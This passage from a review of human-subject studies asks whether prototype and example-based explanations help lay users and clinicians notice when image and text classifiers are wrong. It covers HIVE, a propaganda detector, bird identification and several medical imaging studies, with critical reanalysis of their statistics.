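In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help lay users notice when a model is wrong, running 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. The studies covered two prototype classifiers, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two methods that explain a prediction with a heat map, GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM draws the heat map for an ordinary network that has already been trained, while BagNet is itself a network, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

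In the studies of bird photographs, participants never saw species names, so they had to judge from the explanation rather than from what they knew about birds. A prediction with neither a name nor an explanation would have given them no basis for judging, so Kim and colleagues could not use a prediction-only condition and compared the results with guessing instead.

### Judging one prediction at a time

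In the agreement task, each participant saw ten photographs, each with one prediction and its explanation. Five predictions were right and five were wrong, shown in random order. Participants said whether they thought each prediction was correct and how confident they were.

Prototype explanations include photographs from the training set, which heat maps lack. To make the comparison fairer, *HIVE* repeated its heat-map studies with three photographs of the predicted species added, as its supplementary material describes. The table gives the percentage of predictions that participants accepted as correct.

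| Display | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| GradCAM with three photographs | 83.2 | 63.2 | 20.0 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| BagNet with three photographs | 83.6 | 55.6 | 28.0 |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every display. The difference between the columns shows how well they distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones, since someone who accepted everything would score 100 in both. ProtoPNet did much better than the plain GradCAM heat map, but adding three ordinary photographs raised GradCAM to the same level and BagNet above it. People may gain as much from seeing what the predicted species looks like as from ProtoPNet's part-by-part comparison. The displays can be compared only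 roughly, because each network made different mistakes and participants varied widely.

ProtoTree's display hardly helped lay users notice when the model was wrong. Confusion about how trees work is unlikely to explain this, because participants answered 86.5 per cent of practice questions about a simple decision tree correctly. In another version of the task, participants marked the first fork at which they disagreed with the model. They judged 52.8 per cent of the predictions correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing.

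Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation look for reasons to believe it. Participants did lean towards belief, accepting about 63 per cent of ProtoPNet's predictions when only half were right. But the study's design can't show that the explanations caused this. People may expect a computer to be right whatever it displays, and a good model's mistakes tend to involve species that look alike. The evidence of a lean is clearer for ProtoTree, where participants accepted 62.8 per cent of wrong predictions. For ProtoPNet they accepted 53.6 per cent, which is close enough to 50 to be compatible with guessing, given how much the participants differed.

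### Choosing among four species

The distinction task makes it harder to accept the model's prediction without question. For ProtoPNet, participants saw a photograph with an explanation for each of the model's four highest-scoring species and chose the species they thought was correct. For ProtoTree, they followed the model's path to the last two forks and decided for themselves whether the prototype at each fork was present. Their answers led to one of four species. Participants chose correctly 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

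Both figures measure how often people chose the right answer only on photographs that the models had classified correctly. ProtoPNet's explanations took so long to read that the team cut the task to four photographs per person and left out the model's mistakes. The heat-map studies included wrong predictions, for which people chose among the model's top three species and the true one. People's accuracy fell from 71.2 per cent on correct predictions to 26.4 per cent on wrong ones with GradCAM, and from 45.6 to 32.0 per cent with BagNet. Nobody knows whether people would have done better with prototypes.

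ProtoPNet was right in every case, so the correct answer was always the model's choice. Participants in HIVE did not have the class numbers that workers in the Mechanical Turk comparison of seven methods could tally, and they picked the model's choice only slightly more than half the time.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matched region, on a scale from 1 to 4. For ProtoTree, these ratings were almost uncorrelated with the model's similarity scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, neither statistically significant. They conclude that the model's measure of similarity differs from people's.

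The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker than it sounds. Kim and colleagues looked for a negative correlation, which makes sense if they numbered the model's best match 1 and its worst 10. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what ten data points would give. On this reading, the correlation of −0.52 suggests a fair amount of agreement between people and the model, but ten data points are too few to establish it.

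Participants acted on the similarity they saw. On average, they rated the similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes 2.9 for the species they accepted or chose, and about 2 for those they rejected. They understood that they should compare the pictures, but doing so often led them to the wrong answer.

The team had simplified ProtoPNet's display by removing the heat maps, similarity scores, weights and class totals, according to the supplementary material. They also shuffled the prototypes so that the order would not influence the ratings. Participants therefore couldn't use low similarity scores as a warning, which a full display allows in principle, or defer to the highest total. Even with the simplified display, the ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the heat-map studies.

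People still valued the explanations. Across all the studies, participants said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving. On average, they rated their own understanding of the methods lower after seeing their results, and several said they had expected to do better.

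### Examples that expose the model's mistakes

Whole examples worked better in a small experiment reported in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than a prototype classifier. A separate search retrieved the two training cases nearest to each new case.

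Half of the 26 participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The other half read online biographies and guessed which of five professions each person had. Everyone first decided 16 cases alone, then went through the same 16 with the AI's answers while thinking aloud. Eight cases came with the two similar examples, and the other eight with a feature-based explanation, which showed how much each word or item of data contributed to the prediction. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right in 10 of the 16. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

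| Task | Person alone | AI alone | AI with feature-based explanation | AI with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 71.1 |
| Profession | 60.0 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 71.2 |

Participants did better with examples than either they or the AI had done alone. The gain over working alone was statistically significant for professions and borderline for income. The AI's answers alone probably don't account for the gain, because the feature-based explanations also came with those answers and helped much less, but there was no prediction-only condition to test this directly. The participants were not typical lay users. Most had graduate degrees, and nearly three quarters called themselves experts in machine learning tools or used them often. Thinking aloud may also have made them pay closer attention.

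The gain probably came from showing each example with both its true label and the model's prediction for it, which ProtoPNet doesn't do. Participants could therefore see, for instance, that the model had put two similar people in the wrong income bracket.

According to the published breakdown, participants made 78 decisions with example-based explanations when the AI was wrong. In 23 of these, the AI had also misclassified both examples, and participants were right 20 times. In the other 55, they were right only 14 times (25 per cent), compared with 16 of 78 (21 per cent) with feature-based explanations. Nearly all of the examples' advantage in catching errors thus came from cases in which the AI had misclassified both examples. This warning was also reliable in this study, because the AI never misclassified both examples when its prediction for the new case was right.

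The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the warning deliberately, so the cases may have differed in other ways. But participants' spoken comments support the explanation. When they noticed that the model had been wrong about both examples, most were eager to discredit its new prediction. In some cases they also gave up their own first answer.

Chen, Liao and colleagues point out that prototypes don't directly support this kind of reasoning. ProtoPNet shows the class of each prototype's source photograph but not the model's prediction for that photograph, so a user can notice only that the prototype and the new image look different. An interface could add the missing prediction, but a model that gets almost all of its training photographs right would appear reliable almost every time. Examples from outside the training data would probably be a better warning.

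Such a warning could help people who know little about the task, since they have few other reasons to doubt an answer. The five participants who did worst on their own got 43.8 per cent of answers right, which rose to 52.5 per cent with examples. But people may not ask for the explanations that help them most. Of the eleven participants who preferred feature-based explanations, seven had done better with examples.

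### Similar sentences from a propaganda detector

A prototype classifier for text led readers to make the same mistakes it did. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a model to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles by comparing each sentence with 20 prototypes, each of which stands for a cluster of training sentences. To explain a decision, the model shows the training sentence nearest to each of the five prototypes that most influenced the decision.

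Mechanical Turk workers judged 20 sentences, ten of which the model had classified correctly and ten wrongly. The researchers told them that the model was wrong half the time, to discourage them from trusting it too much. Without any help, workers were right 59 per cent of the time. When they saw the model's prediction with the five similar sentences, they were right on 84 per cent of the sentences the model had classified correctly, but on only 26 per cent of those it had classified wrongly.

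Workers in another group saw the five sentences without the prediction. They were right on 38 per cent of the sentences that the model had misclassified, which suggests that the examples alone led them towards the model's error. Part of the drop from 59 per cent may have other causes. That figure covers all 20 sentences, and the ones the model misclassified may be harder for people too. Five randomly chosen training sentences also lowered accuracy, to 44 per cent, so examples can make people less accurate even when they don't reflect the model's reasoning.

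The display can still raise average accuracy if the model is good enough. Das and colleagues reweighted the responses to simulate models of different accuracy. With a model that is right three quarters of the time, workers who saw both the prediction and the examples would have been right 67 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent without help. With a model that is right half the time, they would have done worse than without help. Average accuracy can therefore improve while people get worse at catching the model's mistakes, and reporting only the average would hide this.

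Das and colleagues also asked workers to predict the model's decision from the five sentences. The workers succeeded 57 per cent of the time when the model was right and 43 per cent when it was wrong. Guessing would have given 40 per cent, so the examples gave them very little help in predicting when the model would go wrong.

### Examples compared with a bare prediction

Neither HIVE nor the propaganda study had a prediction-only condition. Two bird studies included one, but they attached examples to ordinary image networks instead of testing a prototype classifier.

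Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, recruited 274 people, including students and Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant named the species in 12 photographs, saw the AI's suggestion for each, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12. One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the two training photographs that the network encoded most similarly to the one being identified, without labels. A third saw a map of the pixels that had influenced the network, and a fourth saw the similar photographs with these maps drawn on them.

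The table shows relative AI reliance (switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one) and relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong). All figures are percentages.

| Display | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 41.1 | 88.8 | 59.7 | 66.9 |
| Influential pixels | 33.1 | 83.7 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
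| Similar photographs | 49.0 | 79.3 | 58.1 | 65.4 |
| Similar photographs with influential pixels | 50.4 | 72.7 | 57.8 | 63.4 |

People who saw similar photographs gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in about 21 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for those who saw only the prediction. Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw similar photographs and found that their relative self-reliance was significantly lower than that of the prediction-only group. These two groups also accepted more correct advice than the group that saw influential pixels. The examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy after advice was no better than that of people who saw only the prediction.

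The choice of photographs explains much of this. In four of the five cases where the AI was wrong, both similar photographs showed the species it had suggested, so the participant saw a plausible suggestion with two pictures supporting it. ProtoPNet likewise explains a predicted class using only prototypes from that class.

The experiment may have hidden a benefit of showing similar photographs, because everyone, including the prediction-only group, had a reference photograph of each species to compare with the bird. Similar photographs might have done better against a prediction shown without any photographs.

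The second part of the experiment tested whether people could predict the AI's suggestion for a new photograph. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it had suggested, people who saw examples predicted its suggestion far more often than people who saw influential pixels. In the first part, however, the examples had made people more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers.

Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, found a different pattern with 100 participants and four species of black bird. The AI was wrong in half of the 16 cases. Half of the participants saw only its advice. The others also saw random photographs of the predicted species and the most similar photographs of the model's second most likely species. Relative self-reliance was 74.6 per cent with examples and 64.9 per cent without, and relative AI reliance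 was 66.0 per cent with examples and 57.8 per cent without. Both differences favoured the examples, but neither was statistically significant.

The clearer result was that people learned to recognise the birds. Participants took a test with eight photographs before and after the task. Those who saw examples gained 0.63 correct answers on average, while the others lost 0.19, a significant difference. The team excluded one person in the example group whose score had dropped by five, and including them would lower the group's gain to about 0.51.

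As Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues had predicted, people who learned more kept their own answer more often when the AI was wrong. The correlation was weak (0.18) and could have another cause, such as more attentive people both learning more and checking the advice more carefully. But if the learning did help, examples could be useful even to people who don't understand the model. The examples have correct labels even when the prediction is wrong, so users can learn what each species looks like and then judge the bird directly.

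The photographs of a rival species may also have mattered, because they gave people a specific alternative to the AI's answer. ProtoPNet already compares each image with the prototypes of every species, so an interface could show the runner-up's prototypes next to those of the predicted species. The four-way display in HIVE did something similar, but only for correct predictions.

### When the examples contradict the prediction

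Retrieved examples do not always belong to the predicted class. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to study this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI means explainable AI). Their 136 participants ranged from novices to experienced birders. Each named the birds in 12 photographs, then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and answered again. Some participants received a written description of the bird, while the others saw the three training photographs most similar to the new one. These examples again did not come from a prototype classifier.

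The researchers called a set of three examples correct if all three showed the predicted species. In the incorrect sets, at least two showed other species. Each participant saw three cases of each of the four combinations of right or wrong prediction and correct or incorrect examples. In one case, the AI rightly identified a Nashville warbler, but the examples were a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. In another, it mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, while all three examples showed Tennessee warblers. These examples counted as incorrect because they did not match the prediction, even though they showed the bird's true species. The display did not name the species in the examples, so participants had to notice any mismatch with the prediction by eye.

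According to Casolin and colleagues' summary of this experiment, examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were particularly deceptive, and experts were more easily misled by examples that agreed with a wrong suggestion. Both results would follow if people took agreement between the examples and the prediction as a sign that the prediction was right, which is how Casolin and colleagues interpret the first.

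Whether that rule of thumb helps depends on how often it holds. Morrison and colleagues balanced their cases so that the AI was right half the time whether or not the examples agreed with it, so relying on agreement would mislead people in half the cases. In the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, the AI was right in six of the ten cases with two agreeing photographs and in one of the two cases with mixed photographs, so agreement was a weak guide there too. In the income and profession tasks, by contrast, the new prediction was always wrong when both examples were misclassified, and participants made good use of this.

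Before showing users examples, developers could check such a signal by counting how often it accompanies an error on cases outside the training data. This would not reveal whether users notice the signal. Chen, Liao and colleagues suggest asking people from the intended audience to rate how reasonable each explanation looks, then calculating how closely their ratings track the model's errors.

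## Do prototypes improve clinicians' decisions?

Unlike a novice birdwatcher, who has little besides the display to help her question a wrong prediction, a clinician has years of training and often her own diagnosis. A badly matched prototype could therefore give her a concrete reason to reject the model's answer. But if the model is more accurate than she is, she will also do better by simply copying its answers, whatever the prototypes look like.

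Reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of recorded cases, can distinguish between these two possibilities only if they include a condition in which clinicians see the prediction without the prototypes. The most favourable results come from studies that lack this condition and compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who see both the prediction and the prototypes. The benefit looks much smaller when prototypes are added to a prediction that clinicians can already see.

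### Gains from whole systems

In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested ProtoPMed-EEG, a prototype classifier for EEG recordings from intensive care. It sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and a class for everything else. The task is hard even for specialists. Pairs of labellers agreed on average only 52 per cent of the time, so the team took the majority vote as the correct answer.

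Eight people completed the study, among them a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, but no EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with the model. With the model, they saw one similar prototype next to the new recording and a bar chart of the probabilities for the six classes. Average accuracy was 47 per cent alone and 71 per cent with the model. For seizures, the class that matters most, it rose from 45 to 65 per cent.

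The team randomly assigned users to have the model in either the first stage or the second. The study's preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), lists each user's accuracy in per cent.

| User | Alone | With the model | Gain in points | Stage with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 80 | 39 | second |
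| 2 | 40 | 64 | 24 | second |
| 3 | 47 | 65 | 18 | second |
| 5 | 48 | 75 | 27 | second |
| 8 | 52 | 79 | 27 | second |
| 4 | 48 | 82 | 34 | first |
| 6 | 44 | 59 | 15 | first |
| 7 | 56 | 67 | 11 | first |

This crossover design lets us estimate how much of the gain came from practice. Practice inflates the gain of people who have the model in the second stage (27 points on average) and shrinks the gain of those who have it first (20 points). These averages suggest that the model added about 23.5 points and practice about 3.5. The estimate is rough because one group had only three people, but practice clearly can't account for most of the improvement.

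The design can't show whether the prototypes contributed anything, because users could have ignored them and picked the class with the tallest bar. Some results fit that explanation. Pairs of users gave the same answer 62 per cent of the time with the model and 47 per cent without it, as one would expect if they were copying from the same chart. One user found it "useful to have the probabilities", while another thought the AI was worst at finding a comparable EEG. But users took about 32 seconds per recording with the model and 25 without it, so they may have spent some time comparing the two recordings.

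The choice of recordings also limits the study's evidence on how people handle wrong predictions. The team picked recordings on which the experts largely agreed, and these are probably easier for the model too. The user-study results don't include the model's accuracy on the 100 recordings, so it isn't clear whether people rejected any of its mistakes or would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

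All seven users who filled in the final survey felt that working with the model had made them better at recognising the patterns, but the scores offer little support for this. The three who started with the model later scored 49 per cent on their own, against 46 per cent for the five who had not yet used it.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested more experienced readers in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound* and found a smaller gain. Their model, MUP-Net, works much like ProtoPNet but uses three kinds of ultrasound image, which show tissue structure, blood flow and stiffness. They chose prototypes only from lesions with a biopsy result and left out those that had looked borderline to radiologists, so that readers would compare each new lesion with typical cases.

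Nine radiologists with one to 18 years of experience judged 120 lesions, half of them malignant. They first worked alone, then saw the predicted probability of cancer, the best-matching prototypes and each prototype's contribution to the prediction, and could change their original answers. Their average accuracy in calling lesions benign or malignant, calculated from the published results for each reader, rose from 73.7 to 78.7 per cent. The three least experienced radiologists gained 7.5 points and the three most experienced gained 2.5. The accuracy of the two who had done best alone, at 84 and 85 per cent, did not change.

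The effect on biopsies also varied. One first-year radiologist would have sent 52 of the 60 cancers for biopsy instead of 44, but also two more benign lesions. In the table of individual results, six of the nine readers would have ordered fewer biopsies of benign lesions, one would have ordered the same number, and two would have ordered more. The article's text gives the first figure as seven.

Everyone in this study worked alone first, then with the model. A radiologist may correct a mistake just by looking at the case again, and the study had no group that reviewed its answers without the model to show how often this happens. The five-point gain therefore combines the effects of the prediction, the prototypes and the second look.

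Yan and colleagues ran an additional test in which readers saw only the predicted probability, and they conclude that readers made better assessments with the full explanation. This comparison matters most here, but the main text describes it in a few sentences that omit the size of the difference, any significance test and the order in which readers saw the two displays. The result justifies little more than repeating the test more carefully.

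The same study gives one example of how prototypes might help when a prediction is unclear. The model gave a malignant lesion a 55 per cent probability of cancer, which is of almost no use to a radiologist. The largest single contribution came from a malignant prototype, and three of the nine readers became more suspicious of the lesion.

It is less clear whether the prototypes helped readers spot the model's errors, as the team suggests they did. After each case, readers answered questions about the predicted risk, the lesion's resemblance to the prototypes, and the contribution scores. When the model was wrong, most readers objected to the predicted risk and the contribution scores but still accepted the resemblance. They had already made their own diagnoses, which is enough to explain why they objected to the prediction. If the prototypes looked convincing even when the model was wrong,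 their resemblance to the lesion did not help readers notice the error.

### Adding prototypes to a prediction

Nicolson and colleagues included a round with predictions but no prototypes in their study of fetal age, so they could measure the effect of the prototypes separately. Nine of their ten clinicians were sonographers and one was a trainee obstetrician. Each saw 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads per round. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which nobody trains to do. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians had good reason to follow it.

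| Measure | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's two-week range (%) | 35 | 70 | 73 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance (%) | – | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Seconds per image | – | 17.2 | 19.6 |

The prediction reduced the error by 7.8 days, a significant improvement. The prototypes reduced it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be chance (p = 0.6). The small rise in confidence was the only significant difference between the last two columns, and clinicians may have felt more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

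If the researchers had compared only the first and last rounds, as in the breast ultrasound study, they would have found an improvement of 9.2 days with a prototype classifier. About 85 per cent of that improvement came before anyone saw a prototype. A comparison with unaided clinicians can therefore make prototypes seem much more helpful than they are. The prediction may account for a different share of the gains in the other two studies, where the tasks and displays were different.

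Even with both kinds of help, the clinicians' average error was about five days larger than the model's. In the last round, they relied on the model too little about twice as often as they relied on it too much. Prototypes that persuaded people to follow the model more often would therefore have reduced the average error in this study, even if they didn't help people recognise the model's mistakes.

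The prototypes didn't reliably increase clinicians' trust in the model. Average agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but neither change was significant. Between the start and end of the whole study, clinicians became significantly less comfortable with using such a model in their own practice (the average rating fell from 4.3 to 3.5). Because this comparison spans the whole study, it can't separate the effect of the prototypes from the effect of using the model at all.

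The team calculated the p-value for the error with a test for two independent groups, even though the same ten people took part in both rounds. A paired test is usually more sensitive, but here it makes little difference. Applied to the published change in each clinician's error, it gives a p-value of about 0.35 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a deterioration of 1.7 days. The study therefore can't rule out either a useful benefit or slight harm.

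The order of the rounds adds to the uncertainty because every clinician saw the prototypes last. Some of the small improvement may have come from practice with the images or growing familiarity with the model, in which case the prototypes helped even less than it appears. Tiredness or boredom in the third round could also have hidden a benefit. The team could have estimated these effects, as the EEG study did with its crossover, by giving half of the clinicians the prototypes in the second round and taking them away in the third.

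### Differences between clinicians

Some clinicians' errors changed by much more than the average of 1.4 days, in both directions. With the prototypes, six clinicians became more accurate and four less accurate. Two reduced their average error by 7.1 days, while the two who did worst increased theirs by 4.4 and 4.6 days.

Several of these changes are consistent with how much each person followed the model. One of the two clinicians who improved most stayed within the model's range for 49 per cent of images when they saw only the prediction, and for 98 per cent with the prototypes. They told the researchers that seeing where the model was looking had improved their trust and understanding. Another clinician's share fell from 97 to 69 per cent, and their estimates became 4.4 days less accurate. This clinician said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped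 revealing its predictions.

That second clinician found the prototypes unconvincing and followed the model less often. Designers of explanations often hope for this effect, but here the model was usually more accurate than the clinician, so the clinician's estimates got worse.

Following the model more closely can't explain every improvement. The other clinician whose error fell by 7.1 days agreed with the model on only about a third of the images in both rounds. In the free-text comments, this person said that the algorithm had shown where to look, though it was sometimes "completely off". The prototypes may have helped by drawing attention to a useful part of the image, which the clinician then judged independently. Two others had agreed with every prediction before they saw any prototypes, so the prototypes couldn't increase their reliance. One of them said that proof of an algorithm's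 accuracy was all the explanation they needed.

Some clinicians criticised specific faults in the display. One couldn't understand why some explanations showed fetuses of completely different ages. This may have happened because the team had changed the model to let each prototype count towards several age ranges instead of one. Another found that the heat maps and boxes were often unrelated to the test image. This clinician wrote of one region full of ultrasound artefacts, "you cannot analyse that area with the naked eye but maybe the algorithm can". One of the radiologists who rated prototypes of breast lesions had defended the computer in a similar way.

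Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, although with ten people only a very strong relationship would have shown up. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had been helpful tended to improve (a correlation of −0.74 between their rating and the change in error), though the one whose accuracy fell most had described the explanations as interesting. The correlation suggests that clinicians had some sense of whether the prototypes were helping them, but it is of limited practical use because they gave the rating only after they had finished.

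### When prototypes support a wrong diagnosis

The ultrasound study measures the average error over all images, so we can learn little from it about what happens when the model is badly wrong. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, tested this directly with six radiologists at a German university hospital. Four were senior, with more than nine years of experience, and two had three years or less.

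Their model, Proto-Caps, rates on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely a lung nodule on a CT scan is to be malignant. Like a radiologist, it first assesses features such as how round the nodule is, how sharp its edge is and whether it has spikes. For each feature it finds the closest stored prototype, and it then computes the malignancy rating from the encodings of those prototypes. The display can therefore label a picture as an example of a sharp edge, whereas a ProtoPNet user has to guess what a crop illustrates.

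Each radiologist diagnosed 36 nodules. For 12 of them the display showed only the malignancy rating, for another 12 it also showed the feature scores, and for the remaining 12 it showed the rating, the scores and the prototypes. The model was wrong about half of the nodules in each set. A diagnosis counted as correct if it was within one point of the reference rating.

Radiologists were most accurate with the prototypes when the model was right, but when it was wrong, they were less accurate with the prototypes than with the rating alone. Feature scores without pictures had little effect on accuracy when the model was wrong, which suggests that the prototypes caused most of the drop. Radiologists were fairly confident in the model's correct ratings with all three displays, but their confidence in its wrong ratings tended to rise as the display included more explanation.

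With the propaganda detector, similar sentences also drew readers towards the model's errors. Here the effect appeared even though the readers were specialists, five of whom classify lung nodules every day, and the model was designed around their own criteria. Familiar criteria may even make a wrong answer more persuasive, because each step looks like something the radiologist would have done.

The evidence is thin. Each display came with a different set of 12 nodules, only six of which had a wrong rating, so one or two unusually hard nodules could have produced the pattern. The researchers show accuracy only as box plots and report no significance tests. They also point out that the radiologists worked from a single flat image with fixed contrast, without the patient's history. Radiologists normally scroll through the whole scan and adjust the contrast. People who feel unsure of their own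 judgement may be easier to influence, so the effect could be weaker in a real clinic.

The problem was not apparent from the radiologists' opinions. Five of the six said the feature scores helped them somewhat in judging malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Four thought the prototypes made their work easier. They described the explanations as a second opinion and a reminder of what to look for. One said the examples could draw attention to parts of the nodule that a radiologist had missed at first.

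In a later paper on *Proto-Caps*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025) argue that a visible mismatch between a nodule and its prototypes could alert users to an error. They support this with a statistical model that predicted whether a malignancy rating was correct from whether the feature scores were correct, and was right 94.1 per cent of the time. But Proto-Caps's malignancy ratings were correct 93.1 per cent of the time on the same dataset, so always predicting "correct" would have done almost as well. A radiologist also has no list of correct feature scores to check against.

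Based on its user study, the same paper recommends showing the explanations mainly during development and testing. In the clinic, it recommends that the system intervene only when its output suggests that the radiologist has missed a cancer. This would prevent the explanations from reinforcing a wrong "benign" rating, but a false alarm could still come with convincing prototypes.

### Similar images compared with other explanations

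Even if prototypes add little to a prediction, they might still be better than other explanations. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two types of explanation for chest X-rays in a much larger group, with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* A local explanation pointed to the relevant area of the X-ray. A global explanation gave more general reasoning and showed similar images from earlier examinations.

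According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, each physician judged eight cases and saw the patient's clinical history as well as the AI's advice. The researchers simulated the AI and gave it about the accuracy of an expert. A simulation lets researchers decide when the advice is wrong and keep it identical across explanations, which is difficult with a real model. However, it also means no model had used the similar images as prototypes to compute its answer. The experiment therefore tests how physicians respond to this kind of display, regardless of whether it shows how a model reached its answer.

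Prinster and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation affected physicians' diagnostic performance and trust, even when they were unaware of it. This is a reason for caution about the questionnaires in the smaller studies. The sonographers' ratings of how helpful the prototypes were did correlate with their change in accuracy, but if physicians can be influenced without noticing, asking their opinions can't replace measuring their decisions. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, senior author Paul Yi warned radiologists against relying too much on the computer, "because AI is not always right".

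The preference for local explanations is a problem for whole-case prototypes, which leave the physician to find the relevant area. ProtoPNet's display combines both approaches by marking a region and showing a similar region from an older image. The chest X-ray experiment doesn't show whether physicians would benefit from that combination. Because it compared two explanations with each other, it also can't show whether either is better than the prediction alone.

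A study of skin diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 included a prediction-only condition. Zewe describes the study for MIT News in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Participants saw a photograph with the AI's prediction and its confidence. In the prediction-only condition they saw nothing else, while the other conditions added similar images, a heat map, or a plain-language explanation from a large language model. Primary care clinicians listed the diseases that could explain the picture, and people without medical training had the easier task of deciding whether a mole was cancerous.

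The clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Zewe gives no separate figures for the similar images, so the size and statistical significance of the difference are unclear. Like the ultrasound study, this result shows no clear advantage from adding examples to a prediction. The article doesn't describe the similar images as the basis of the prediction, so the result is best treated as evidence about another example-based explanation, not about a prototype classifier.

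The study's results on wrong advice differ from those of the Proto-Caps experiment, however. The primary care clinicians were resilient to incorrect explanations, and the authors think this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it. People without medical training often used the explanation to form their opinion, and followed it even when it was wrong. The two groups had different tasks, so medical training may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the authors' reasoning could also account for the Proto-Caps result, because those radiologists were working with unfamiliar images and had less to check the model against.

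The timing of the explanation may also matter. In the skin study, people deferred more to the AI if they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. In the breast and fetal ultrasound studies, clinicians recorded an answer before they saw any of the model's output. In the EEG and Proto-Caps studies, the model's answer appeared with the case. This could have made users more willing to copy it, which would enlarge both the gain in the EEG study and the harm from wrong ratings in the Proto-Caps study.

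### The size of the studies

A systematic review reaches a somewhat more favourable conclusion about examples. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations. In several of these, explanations based on examples or named medical concepts were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures. Explanations that highlight parts of an image were associated mainly with better opinions, and their link to better decisions was less clear.

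The examples may not have caused these improvements. According to the review, studies with a comparison typically measure clinicians' performance with and without explainable AI. If clinicians in the second condition didn't see a prediction either, the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions, a limitation it shares with the EEG and breast ultrasound studies. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile".

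The reviewers also rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however good its design. With ten to 19 clinicians, the rating can be moderate at best. The EEG study with eight users, the breast ultrasound study with nine and the Proto-Caps study with six would therefore all be rated high risk. The fetal ultrasound study has just enough clinicians for a moderate rating, while the chest X-ray study, with 220 physicians, far exceeds the upper threshold of 20. The reviewers admit that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

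Even 20 clinicians would probably be too few to measure what prototypes add to a prediction. In the fetal ultrasound study, the clinicians' changes in error had a standard deviation of about 4.3 days, three times the average improvement. If other clinicians vary as much, a study would need about 80 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true improvement of 1.4 days.

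## How can an expert remove a prototype from a trained model?

A radiologist who finds that a model diagnoses pneumonia partly from the lettering on an X-ray can override those diagnoses one by one, or ask to have the prototype that matches the lettering removed. Some removal methods ensure only that this prototype no longer affects the model's diagnoses, while others also try to keep the model accurate or to stop another prototype from matching the same lettering.

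### Correcting the reason as well as the answer

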